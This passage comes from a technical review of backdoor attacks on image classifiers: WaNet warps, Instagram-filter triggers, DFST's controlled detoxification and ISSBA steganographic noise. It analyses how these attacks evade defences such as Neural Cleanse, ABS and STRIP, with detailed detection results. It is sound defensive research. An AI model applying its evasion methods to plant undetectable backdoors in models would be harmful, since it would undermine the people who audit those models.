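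This effect of training on warped images was not obvious in advance. Alaifari and colleagues trained two digit classifiers to resist their deformations, then attacked them with ordinary pixel noise computed separately for each image. The attack succeeded on every image, so resistance to warps gave no protection against added noise. These were clean models, and attacking a single image differs from searching for one universal trigger. Still, the result suggests that noise mode works against small masks because the altered warps happen to contain the same artefacts that the scattered points imitate.

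There are a few reasons for caution about the Neural Cleanse results:

- The anomaly index is not very stable. In the notes to the published code, *Warping based Backdoor Attack release*, Nguyen and Tran warn that it may vary from run to run. An index just below 2 is therefore weak evidence, and the clear change in the recovered patterns is more convincing.
- On CelebA, the recovered patterns were small and sparse for clean and backdoored models alike. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the subtle differences between faces. WaNet may have passed there partly because the other labels also had small masks, which makes the comparison between labels less useful.
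- Strictly, the experiment shows only that Neural Cleanse found no small substitute in the models with noise mode. A better optimizer might find one, as in Tao and colleagues' sea turtle example.

### Trigger exclusivity

The WaNet models with and without noise mode have the same kind of trigger, but trigger exclusivity is higher with noise mode. Nguyen and Tran similarly write in their conference slides that noise mode should "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field".

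*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring exclusivity by searching for the largest change to a trigger's pixel values that still leaves the backdoor working. Exclusivity is close to 0% if the values can change almost as far as the colour range allows, and close to 100% if the slightest change disables the trigger. An ordinary BadNets patch scored close to 0%, which fits the wide range of working patches that Qiao and colleagues recovered from a single backdoor.

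Low exclusivity appears to make a backdoor easier to detect. *Gradient Shaping*, by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, compared ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including WaNet. For each attack, it measured how much disturbance of the trigger the model tolerated and how well Neural Cleanse separated ten backdoored models from ten clean ones. Models that tolerated more disturbance (lower exclusivity) were easier to detect, and tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection scores (r² = 0.60). This is a rough estimate from only ten attacks, and other causes may contribute, such as whether the blending formula can express the trigger at all.

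Qiu et al. and Zhu et al. both found that an attacker can train a model so that even an ordinary patch is hard to invert.

The attacker's mask and pattern remain a valid solution however exclusive a patch backdoor is, even if the optimizer fails to find them. A warp has no such solution, so the search depends entirely on substitutes. If training removes the small ones, even a perfect optimizer could find nothing better than the large masks that clean labels need.

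A single percentage cannot fully describe exclusivity, because a backdoor may work after one kind of change to the triggered image but not after another. WaNet models trained with noise mode do not respond to altered warps, but they work well under some other disturbances. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, which degrades the images. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target label.

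Overlaying another image on a WaNet input disrupts the warp and breaks the trigger. This lets WaNet evade STRIP, a defence that mixes each input with several clean images and flags it if the predicted label hardly changes, as happens with a conspicuous patch. STRIP did not flag the WaNet inputs because their predictions varied as they would for a clean image.

The WaNet trigger's tolerance of being photographed with a phone camera is weak evidence about whether a small mask and pattern would activate the backdoor. Noise mode does not train the model on painted dots, so it affects Neural Cleanse's search only indirectly.

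### How far backdoors respond to altered triggers

Other experiments also show that tolerance depends on the kind of change. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that attacks whose trigger always has the same appearance and position in training are vulnerable when the trigger in later images does not match. This is compatible with the near-zero exclusivity of the BadNets patch, because Qiu and colleagues changed only the colours inside the patch and left it in place. A patch can tolerate extensive recolouring and still stop working when it moves.

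*Lilith* offers more detailed evidence. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, trained models on a single trigger and then tested them with related triggers that had never appeared in training. In their standard CIFAR-10 experiment, only 1% of the training images carried the trigger. The results were as follows:

| Trigger at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The trigger from training | 99.5% |
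| Variants that a program designed to have a similar effect inside the network | 97.1% |
| Random variants from the same family, kept only if their effect was similar | 93.5% |
| Random variants from the same family, without this selection | 75.0% |
| Variants from outside the family | 10.1% |

With ten classes, 10.1% is about chance level. The family consists of all triggers reachable from the original by limited changes in certain chosen directions. A backdoor can thus respond to many triggers it was not trained on and still not respond at all to others. Feng and colleagues conclude that similarity in internal activity is what matters, and that pixel similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient.

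Such high rates are possible but not typical. Feng and colleagues designed the original trigger to generalize, and most of the earlier attacks they compared, including WaNet, lost more of their success when the trigger changed. They also selected the variants for their effect inside the network and for being hard to see, without requiring a small mask. A backdoor may therefore have many working variants, none of which is a small mask and pattern.

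Abad and colleagues' noise patterns, which differ from image to image, leave a similar gap for WaNet. Changing pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels made a WaNet model assign the target label to 99% of CIFAR-10 images. When the noise could produce any wrong label, only about 1% of the images received the target label, so for most images the target was not the easiest wrong label to reach.

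Abad and colleagues' WaNet models also differ from Nguyen and Tran's. Abad and colleagues used standard poisoning and describe no training on altered warps, which WaNet calls noise mode. The attacker's own warp worked on only 60% of the images, compared with 99.55% in the original experiment. Their results therefore provide little evidence about models trained with noise mode.

*GARD* (2026) examines backdoors in models that learn to match pictures with text. One of them, BadCLIP, has a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner as its trigger. A different patch, 32 × 32 pixels and in the centre of the image, still exposed the backdoor, because the target's average probability rose more than that of any other of the 1,000 possible classes. This agrees with the evidence that patch backdoors can be activated by other patches.

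The same study compared local changes, confined to a patch, with global changes spread over the whole image. BadCLIP's target class ranked first under the local change and 147th under the global one, while the target class of another backdoor, BadVision, ranked 218th under the local change and first under the global one. A defender who tried only patches would have missed BadVision, even though the model responded to a global change that was not the attacker's trigger. A WaNet model with noise mode may also respond to some whole-image substitutes for its trigger, but a substitute would help Neural Cleanse only if its mask norm were well below those of the other labels.

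## Photo-filter and style triggers

A photo filter, like those on Instagram, changes the colours and tones of a whole picture. An attacker can use one as a trigger by filtering some training images and giving them the target label. The filter doesn't move any shapes in the picture or add any objects.

Liu and colleagues tested two filter triggers, Nashville and Gotham, in their work on ABS. Nashville gives a photo a 1980s look by making it yellowish and raising its contrast. Gotham turns it into a high-contrast black-and-white picture with a bluish tone. Later tests also used other filters, including 1977, Kelvin and Moon, which anyone can apply with free software such as PyPI's *library for instagram filters*.

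Filters work well as triggers. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the Nashville and Gotham filters in 44 models. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the average attack success rate was at least 98.7% for every combination of network and filter. On ImageNet, it was 93.8% for Nashville and 98.3% for Gotham. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by up to 4.6 points on GTSRB.

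People can easily see these filters, but Liu and colleagues argue that a trigger does not have to be small or hidden, because nobody sees it until the attacker uses it. Filtered photos are also common, so one more may not look suspicious. However, a filter can be a drastic change for a classifier. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested nine classifiers without backdoors on images with an Instagram filter. The classifiers recognized only 16% to 68% of the images.

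### What the blending formula can express

According to *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), filters are more complicated than patches because the change they make depends on the image and affects every pixel. A mask and pattern can also make changes with these properties. A white square brightens a dark pixel more than a light one, so its effect depends on the image, and a faint watermark covers every pixel. Whether a mask and pattern can reproduce a filter depends on how the filter maps old colours to new ones.

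For a fixed mask m and pattern t, the blending formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t makes the new colour value a straight-line function of the old one, with slope 1 − m. This slope lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for red, green and blue. If two images differ at a pixel, blending multiplies the difference by the slope, so it can shrink the difference or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it.

The following table applies this to five common effects of photo filters. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

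| Effect | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fade towards one colour | 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.38 and 0.66 | A slope of 0.7 in every channel |
| Higher contrast | 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.65 | A slope of 1.5 |
| Darker mid-tones | 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 0.25 and 1 | A curve |
| Yellow tint | Blue values halve, red and green stay the same | A slope of 0.5 in blue and 1 in red and green |
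| Black and white | Each channel becomes the average of all three | A new red value that depends on the old green and blue |

Only the fade fits the formula, with a mask of 0.3 everywhere and a pattern colour of 0.8 in this example. Higher contrast increases the difference between two values, which no mask can do. Darker mid-tones don't fit either, because a straight line that leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged also leaves 0.5 unchanged. K-Arm gives each channel its own mask value, so it could also express the yellow tint, but not the other three effects.

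A warp falls outside the blending formula for a different reason, because each pixel's new colour depends on neighbouring pixels. A simple colour filter uses only the pixel's own colour, and may even be linear. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the Nashville filter as applying the same linear transformation to every pixel's value. If so, Nashville falls outside the formula only because its higher contrast needs a slope above 1, which the formula doesn't allow.

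Gotham combines several of the effects in the table. TrojAI's published code for its version first raises the brightness and reduces the colour saturation to a tenth. It then mixes in 20% of a dark blue, adjusts the mid-tones along a curve and raises the contrast twice. The blue fits the formula exactly, with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel, but the loss of saturation doesn't, because ImageMagick, which the code uses, calculates it from all three channels together. The two contrast steps multiply differences between mid-tones by about 1.4, which more than cancels the factor of 0.8 from the blue fade. A mask and pattern could therefore copy Gotham's blue tint, but not the complete filter.

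### Why a fade has a large mask norm

A filter that fits the formula can still escape the outlier test because its mask norm is too large. A 30% fade of a 32 × 32 image has a mask norm of 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on GTSRB, the target label was no longer an outlier when the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, a norm of 196. A uniform fade exceeds that norm at a strength of just over 19%.

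The attacker's trigger has a mask norm of 307, but the search may find a smaller one. If the model also reacts to the same fade in a single 8 × 8 corner, for example, a mask with a norm of about 19 is enough. A fade meets the first two conditions for detection, since the formula can express it and it is the same for all images. It fails the third, a small mask, so detection depends on the search finding a smaller trigger that also works.

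Blended-image triggers, which mix a fixed picture such as a translucent Hello Kitty into every image, have the same problem. The blending formula can represent this trigger exactly, using the same mask value at every pixel. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), that value is 0.2, so the norm on a 32 × 32 image would be about 205. Cheng, Tao and colleagues give the example of a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. Each new pixel is 70% original and 30% trigger, so the norm is the same as for the 30% fade. Qiu, Ma and colleagues write in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) that a transparent trigger over the whole image easily defeats many defences, including Neural Cleanse, although they do not test this.

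A blended picture may be easier to detect than a uniform fade of the same norm because the picture has local details, such as the outline of a cartoon character's ear, that the fade lacks. A network that has learned to recognize one of these details might respond to a small mask that draws only that detail.

The mask norm is also poorly suited to measuring filters, because a filter may change thousands of pixels even though a few numbers can describe it. *TOP* (2021) observes that filters are large by any of the usual pixel norms. It therefore limits the size of a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights applied at every position in the image. It reports that this significantly improved the detection of Instagram triggers.

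### Evidence about small substitutes

The blending formula cannot express the Nashville or Gotham filters, but small masks might still activate these backdoors. Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that the standard search rarely finds such masks. Even with all the training images, Neural Cleanse identified the target label in only 17% to 33% of the models with filter backdoors, depending on the network and dataset.

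When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with one image per class and a tenfold larger optimizer step size, its detection rate on filter-backdoored ResNet networks rose from 17% to 67%. The share of clean models it correctly passed fell from 85% to 70%, so some of the improvement may come from more false alarms overall. However, a detection counted only if the flagged labels included the true target, and a random false alarm would usually fall on one of the nine other labels. Some of the backdoored models may therefore have had small substitute triggers that the standard settings missed. But with only ten images, a small mask can work on all of them and still fail on most others.

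Cheng, Liu and colleagues found another sign that filter backdoors can depend on fragile features. They retrained backdoored models on clean images with added noise chosen to mislead the model as much as possible, a standard way to make a classifier less sensitive to small pixel changes. The success of a simple filter trigger fell by up to 58%, while a patch trigger remained effective. They suggest that the filter models had learned features that such noise disrupts. The noise covers the whole image, so the result does not show that a small mask would work.

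### How ABS searches for a filter

ABS begins with the neurons inside the network. Liu and colleagues reason that a backdoor that works on every image should leave at least one "compromised neuron", which can switch the output to the target label regardless of what the image shows. One clean image per label is therefore enough for the search.

ABS runs a clean image through the network and selects a neuron. It varies the neuron's activation, the value it passes to the next layer, while keeping the other neurons in that layer fixed, and records the score of every label at each step. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a normal image, to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's answer to "car".

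The time needed to calculate these curves exactly could grow exponentially with the number of layers. ABS samples them instead, and takes more samples wherever three neighbouring points do not lie on a straight line.

To find the most suspicious neurons, ABS measures how far each neuron can raise each label's score. It uses the smallest rise across the clean images, so a neuron that affects only some images ranks low. For each neuron, it then calculates the gap between the largest rise and the second largest. Ordinary neurons often raise the scores of several labels that share a visual feature, while a compromised neuron tends to raise only the target label's score. ABS keeps the ten neurons with the largest gaps.

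For each of these neurons, ABS optimizes a change to the image that raises the neuron's activation but has little effect on the others in its layer. For patches, the change is a mask and pattern. For filters, ABS calculates the maximum, minimum and average colours in a small window around each pixel. It then replaces the pixel with a weighted combination of these values and the original colour. The optimizer adjusts the weights, which ABS applies across the whole picture as a small image-processing kernel.

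The weights are not limited to between 0 and 1, so the kernel can raise the contrast. ABS encourages the filtered image to resemble the original, using SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, and does not penalize the number of pixels the kernel changes.

Finally, ABS applies the recovered filter to clean images the optimizer did not use and measures what fraction the network assigns to the target label. A success rate far above what random neurons produce indicates a backdoor.

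### ABS on filter models

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the filters recovered from backdoored models had success rates of 90% to 100% for every combination of network and dataset. The highest rates for clean models were 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, 33% to 65% on GTSRB and 20% on ImageNet. The gap between the two was narrow for some CIFAR-10 networks, although only two of the 20 clean models of one type reached 80%.

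ABS did less well on some other filters. Cheng, Tao and colleagues, several of whom also developed ABS, tested it on models that recognize artificial traffic signs in street scenes. For each trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The filter version of ABS classified 90% of the models correctly for the Nashville filter, but only 60% for the Toaster filter. Neural Cleanse was close to chance on both, with 55% and 45%.

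Cheng, Tao and colleagues explain that a single linear template may not represent every filter. Instagram's Toaster filter, for instance, also darkens the edges of the picture, which a kernel that treats every position alike cannot do. The blending formula can reproduce the darkening with a black pattern and a mask that grows stronger towards the edges, but the norm of that mask would not be small.

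The choice of template also matters for ordinary patches, on which ABS was 93% accurate with its patch version and 80% accurate with its filter version. A defender who does not know what kind of trigger to expect has to try both versions, and both may fail to fit the trigger.

ABS also assumes that exciting one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried three training methods that spread a backdoor's effect over more neurons. ABS still detected all the resulting models, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

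Qiu, Ma and colleagues found the assumption much less reliable. They trained CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models with a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 3.5% of the image. When 11% of the training images carried the patch, the attack worked on more than 99% of test images, but the triggers that ABS recovered fell short of the 88% success rate that its published code requires for detection. The researchers suggest that with fewer patched training images, the backdoor spreads across many neurons, none of which is enough by itself.

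In another test, they planted the backdoor in a clean model, changing each weight by at most 0.01. The attack again worked on nearly all images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the best trigger that ABS found worked on 22% of images in the backdoored model and 21% in the clean one.

Liu and colleagues had reported success rates of 90% or more for the triggers recovered from patch models they trained themselves, including some with only 1% or 9% triggered training images. They gave one figure for three models with different shares of triggered images, and Qiu, Ma and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this figure refers to the best case. The new tests used only patches, but ABS uses the same neuron analysis to look for filters, so an attacker could probably hide a filter in the same way.

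### DFST, a learned style as the trigger

Cheng, Liu and colleagues designed deep feature space trojan (DFST), an attack that avoids both simple colour formulas and easily identifiable neurons. It uses a neural network to restyle images, in their experiments to look like photos taken at sunset. The attacker keeps this network secret and uses it to create triggered images. The pixel changes differ from image to image, and no short list of colour adjustments describes them. DFST requires the attacker to control the training process, whereas an ordinary filter backdoor requires only tampering with the training data.

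The style network comes from CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs. One network turns ordinary images into sunset images, and another turns them back. Two more networks check whether the results look like real images from each collection. Training also requires that an image be nearly unchanged after both conversions, which discourages the style network from replacing the image's content. Cheng, Liu and colleagues used 250 sunset photos and a tenth of the classifier's training images.

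Initial training on a mixture of ordinary images and sunset images with the target label produced a working backdoor, but the classifiers had often learned something much simpler than the sunset style. In one example, a plain colour filter that made images purplish also activated the backdoor. The sunset images contained this purplish tone among many other features, and the classifier could reach high training accuracy by relying on it. ABS could recover a linear transformation equivalent to this substitute trigger.

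DFST removes such shortcuts through a process called controlled detoxification:

1. The attacker compares the classifier's neurons on ordinary and sunset versions of the same images, and selects those that react most strongly to the sunset style.
2. A small network, the feature injector, learns to alter ordinary images so that they excite these neurons and produce the target label, while still looking similar to the originals.
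3. The attacker adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the classifier.
4. The attacker repeats the process until the injector no longer finds a simple feature that works, or the computing budget runs out.

In the published example, the injector mostly produced colour filters in the first two rounds and subtler changes in the third. Like WaNet's noise mode, detoxification raises trigger exclusivity, but it targets the shortcuts that classifier has learned instead of using random alterations.

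Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers. After the initial training, before detoxification, the sunset trigger worked on 85.2% to 99.9% of images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. On the six CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models, both figures changed little during detoxification. The detection results were as follows:

| Dataset | Network | Neural Cleanse anomaly index | ABS before detoxification | ABS after detoxification |
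|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 1.629 | Detected | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 1.853 | Detected | Missed |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 1.790 | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB | NiN | 1.853 | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB | VGG | 1.529 | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB | ResNet32 | 1.918 | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face | VGG | 1.440 | Missed | Missed |
| VGG-Face | ResNet50 | 1.798 | Missed | Missed |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 1.308 | Missed | Missed |

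ABS detected five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. Measurements on one GTSRB model help explain why. Each round of detoxification left fewer neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger, especially in the early layers, and the number from which the injector could recover a working feature fell even faster. Cheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining neurons worked together to represent more complex features, so the optimizer could no longer recover the trigger from any one of them. ABS missed the other four models even before detoxification, so a style trigger can be too difficult for it without that step.

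Neural Cleanse missed all nine models because every anomaly index was below 2. Cheng, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's global effect, which they say requires a very large pattern in pixel space. In the examples they show, the target label's pattern is about the same size as those of two other labels.

Their explanation is incomplete. A large trigger can have a small substitute, as the Trojan Square model showed, so the search must also have failed to find one here. The evidence for a clear failure is also weaker for some models than others. The highest index was 1.918, close to the threshold, and Cheng, Liu and colleagues do not report indices for the corresponding clean models.

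The paper also does not report Neural Cleanse results from before detoxification, so it is unclear whether that step made a difference. It may not have been necessary against Neural Cleanse. ABS could easily find the purple filter as a substitute because a kernel can describe it with a few weights. Neural Cleanse would need a mask over most of the image to produce a similar tint, and the mask's norm might be no smaller than those of clean labels.

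## Invisible steganographic triggers (ISSBA)

The invisible sample-specific backdoor attack (ISSBA, sometimes SSBA) makes its triggers with steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. *Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who hides the same short text in every triggered image. A neural network writes the text as faint noise across the whole image, and the noise differs from image to image.

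The trigger is therefore both hard to see and different for every image. These properties affect Neural Cleanse in different ways, and a trigger can have one without the other. For example, a faint fixed pattern is hard to see but the same in every image, and a bright patch can change colour from image to image.

### How the encoder hides the text

The attacker trains two networks, an encoder and a decoder, together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a text and returns a slightly altered image, and the decoder learns to recover the text from it. Li, Li and colleagues took the settings for both networks from StegaStamp, an earlier program for hiding messages in photographs.

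Training minimizes a weighted sum of four errors. One of them is high when the decoder misreads the text. The other three keep the altered image close to the original:

- the squared difference between the pixels of the two images
- LPIPS, a distance that compares how another neural network represents the two images, and which roughly follows human judgement
- the score of a critic network, which learns to tell altered images from originals

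The encoder learns to add noise that the decoder can read but people overlook. The least noticeable noise depends on the image, so the encoder produces a different pattern for each one.

The text can be the target label's name, its number or a random character. The attacker runs the encoder on some of the training images, gives them the target label and passes the data to the victim, who trains a classifier as usual. Unlike in DFST, the attacker does not control this training and does not need to know what kind of network the victim uses. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs the encoder on a new image with the same text. The decoder is used only to train the encoder. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different kind of image. Triggers from an encoder trained on faces worked 99.4% of the time on photographs of objects.

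### Results on photographs and faces

Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images per class, and on 100 people from the MS-Celeb-1M face dataset, with 380 images per person split between training and testing. All images were 224 × 224 pixels, the classifier was a ResNet-18, and 10% of the training images carried the trigger.

"Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers" compared ISSBA with two triggers that are the same in every image. The BadNets trigger was a white 20 × 20 square with crossed lines in the bottom right corner. The blended trigger was the same square at 10% strength. The table below shows the changes to the ImageNet photographs in brightness levels out of 255. The typical change is the root mean square over the whole image, calculated from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

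| Trigger | ASR, photographs | ASR, faces | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 99.7% | 100% | 13 | 236 |
| Blended square | 95.8% | 99.1% | 1.3 | 23 |
| ISSBA noise | 99.5% | 100% | 11 | 83 |

ISSBA lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Its success rate was above 95% on both datasets even when only 2% of the training images carried the trigger.

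Neural Cleanse gave the ISSBA models a lower anomaly index than the models with the two square triggers. Li, Li and colleagues state this ranking in the text but show the values only in a bar chart. For both square triggers, the search recovered a pattern containing something like the white square in the right corner. For ISSBA, it returned patterns that Li, Li and colleagues call meaningless.

With another network, VGG-16, ISSBA again had the lowest index of the three attacks on photographs, but it had the highest on faces. Li, Li and colleagues still consider ISSBA the more resistant attack on faces, because the recovered pattern did not resemble the trigger. But the outlier test does not require any resemblance, as the Trojan Square model showed, so a high index for the target label would still count as a detection. They do not report which label had the smallest mask, so Neural Cleanse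 may have singled out the wrong one.

### Visibility and mask size

The mask norm measures how much of an image a trigger overwrites, which is not the same as how easily people see it. Suppose an attacker uses a fixed faint pattern that shifts every pixel by 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The blending formula moves a pixel by m·(t − x). A mid-grey pixel has a value of about 127.5, so even pure black or pure white is only 127.5 levels away. The smallest mask value that can shift the pixel by 4 levels is therefore:

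m = 4 / 127.5 = 8/255 ≈ 0.031

The mask must have this value at every pixel, so its norm grows with the size of the image. The table below compares the faint pattern with solid and blended squares.

| Trigger | Image size | Mask norm | Share of the largest possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 4 × 4 square | 32 × 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Faint pattern, 4 levels | 32 × 32 | 32 | 3.1% |
| Blended 20 × 20 square | 224 × 224 | 40 | 0.08% |
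| White 20 × 20 square | 224 × 224 | 400 | 0.8% |
| Faint pattern, 4 levels | 224 × 224 | 1,574 | 3.1% |

In the larger image, the faint pattern's norm is almost four times the white square's and about 40 times the blended square's. Yet Li, Li and colleagues call the blended square quite obvious, especially on a dark background.

The calculation is approximate because the blending formula cannot add the same amount to every pixel. With a white pattern and a mask value of 8/255, a black pixel becomes 8 levels brighter, a mid-grey pixel becomes 4 levels brighter, and a white pixel stays the same. A mask and pattern can therefore imitate a fixed faint pattern closely but not exactly. A network trained on the original pattern would probably also respond to the imitation, since the two differ by only a few levels.

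On 32 × 32 images, Neural Cleanse should be able to detect such a pattern, because Wang and colleagues could still detect white squares with a norm of 196 and the pattern's norm is far lower. On 224 × 224 images, the pattern has about the same norm as a solid 40 × 40 square and may be harder to detect.

Whether the faint pattern stands out as well in large images as in small ones depends on the masks for the clean labels. If those masks grew in proportion to the number of pixels, it would stand out equally well at both sizes, because its share of the image is the same. But classifiers of large photographs can have fairly small triggers for clean labels. Tao and colleagues' sea turtle trigger had a mask norm of at most 822, about half that of the faint pattern. That trigger only had to work on turtles, though, and a mask that works on every class would probably be larger. Invisibility alone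 may therefore hide a trigger from Neural Cleanse in large images but not in small ones, but this prediction comes from arithmetic and not from an experiment.

The noise in ISSBA is considerably stronger than 4 levels. If it shifted every pixel of a mid-grey photograph by 11 levels, the mask norm would be about 4,300. Uneven noise with the same root mean square could have a smaller norm. By this measure of pixel change, ISSBA alters an image almost as much as the white square does. People overlook the change because the encoder spreads it over the picture and fits it to the content.

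### How much the variation matters

No universal trigger can reproduce noise that the encoder computes separately for each image. But noise patterns that look different may still have the same effect on the classifier.

Li, Li and colleagues tested this by adding to each test image the noise that the encoder had made for another test image, chosen at random. This noise produced the target label for 23.3% of the photographs and 98.1% of the faces. They suggest that the noise transfers better between faces because most faces have similar features.

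The result for faces implies that a nearly universal noise pattern exists. The 98.1% figure is an average over many pairs of images, so, apart from sampling error, at least one of the encoder's patterns must work on about 98% of the faces. That is close to the 99% that Neural Cleanse aims for.

Variation between images therefore cannot fully explain the ResNet-18 face model's low anomaly index. Mask size is a better explanation. The typical change in the face images was about 9 levels, which corresponds to a mask norm of up to roughly 3,500 on mid-grey pixels. The search would have had to find either a large mask that imitates the noise or a smaller substitute.

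Variation matters more for photographs, because noise made for one image usually fails on another. Even so, 23.3% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes, so some of what the classifier has learned to recognize must carry over between images.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition of sample-specific triggers, in which a trigger made for one image must not activate the backdoor on any other. It lists ISSBA as an attack of this kind, but the photograph model only partly fits the definition and the face model doesn't fit it at all.

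### Does detection require a shared trigger?

Li, Li and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse and other defences succeeded only because earlier attacks used the same trigger on all images. They write that a reconstructed trigger is valid only if the attacker uses one trigger for every image. Ma and colleagues make the same claim about methods that reconstruct triggers.

The claim is correct if the aim is to recover the attacker's trigger. But the outlier test needs only a small substitute trigger, and ISSBA models could have one. All triggered images contain the same text, written by the same encoder, and a classifier can learn the backdoor by recognizing any trace these images share.

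This trace does not seem to depend much on what the picture shows. Li, Li and colleagues ran the encoder on images from another dataset, Microsoft COCO, and on images made of random pixels. The backdoored classifiers assigned the target label to at least 99.9% of the images in each set.

ISSBA also has no step comparable to WaNet's noise mode or DFST's detoxification, so the victim's training does not penalize a classifier for using some crude sign of the noise as a substitute for the trigger.

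These arguments make a universal substitute plausible, but they do not show that it has a small mask. Later experiments provide some evidence.

### Repair experiments on smaller images

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares methods for removing backdoors, including Neural Cleanse's repair, which retrains the model with the recovered trigger. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images (*BackdoorBench*, 2024). For each model, 10% of the training images carried the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates before and after repair.

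| Dataset | Trigger | Before repair | After retraining on clean images only | After Neural Cleanse repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Picture blended over the whole image | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA noise | 97.9% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Picture blended over the whole image | 99.7% | 97.7% | 93.2% |
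| Tiny ImageNet | ISSBA noise | 97.7% | 91.6% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair removed ISSBA's backdoor almost completely, even though ISSBA's noise varies from image to image. It did not remove the backdoor that blends the same picture into every image. These results are the opposite of what Li, Li and colleagues' claim implies.

The search probably found a substitute for the ISSBA trigger. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack working on 74.8% of images, so the recovered trigger seems to be what made the repair work. In the blended model, the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images were identical to two decimal places before and after the repair, which suggests that Neural Cleanse found no suspicious label and left the model unchanged. These conclusions are indirect because the paper reports success rates after repair, not anomaly indices.

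The search by Li, Li and colleagues did recover a blended trigger, but that trigger was a faint 20 × 20 square with a norm of only 40. The blended picture here covers the whole image, which at the strength of the Hello Kitty example means a norm of about 205. The two results are compatible if mask size matters more than whether the images share a trigger.

On Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse reduced ISSBA's success rate only to 53.5%. Tiny ImageNet has 20 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and its images have four times as many pixels, so it is unclear which difference made the repair harder. The difficulty is not limited to ISSBA, since *BackdoorBench* found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. Still, Neural Cleanse repaired the patch model equally well on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which fits the expectation that triggers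 covering the whole image become harder to handle as images grow.

### Conflicting detection results

In *SoK* (2023), a comparison of different kinds of trigger, Neural Cleanse flagged the ISSBA models built on AlexNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, but not the one built on GoogLeNet. In the three models it flagged, it identified more than one label as the target.

The set-up differed from that of Li, Li and colleagues. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, with the images enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels. Only 2% of the training images carried the trigger. The networks were pretrained on other images, and most of their layers were frozen while the rest were trained on the new task and the backdoor. ISSBA's success rate was at most 90%, compared with more than 99% in the original experiments.

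These detections are weak evidence for a substitute trigger. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse missed a BadNets patch on VGG-19 and identified the wrong target label for one on GoogLeNet, although it should handle patches well. *SoK* also reports no results for clean versions of the models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The 95% confidence level for an anomaly index above 2 applies to one label at a time. If mask norms followed a bell curve, about one in five clean models with ten labels would have at least one label flagged by chance. Qiu, Ma and colleagues therefore overstate what the index shows when they write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

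The tests suggest that Neural Cleanse works better against ISSBA on small images with few classes than on large photographs with many, which agrees with the calculation of mask norms. However, the experiments also differ in the network, the share of triggered images and the training method, and none of them varies one of these factors alone. Large images do not always prevent Neural Cleanse from detecting the attack, since the VGG-16 face model has a high anomaly index at 224 × 224 pixels.

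### Faint triggers inside the network

A trigger that barely changes the pixels may still cause a large change inside the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the footprints of ten backdoor attacks in input, feature and parameter space. The input footprint is how much the trigger changes the image. The feature footprint is how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones in the network's second-to-last layer. The parameter footprint is how strongly the backdoor depends on a few channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature across an image.

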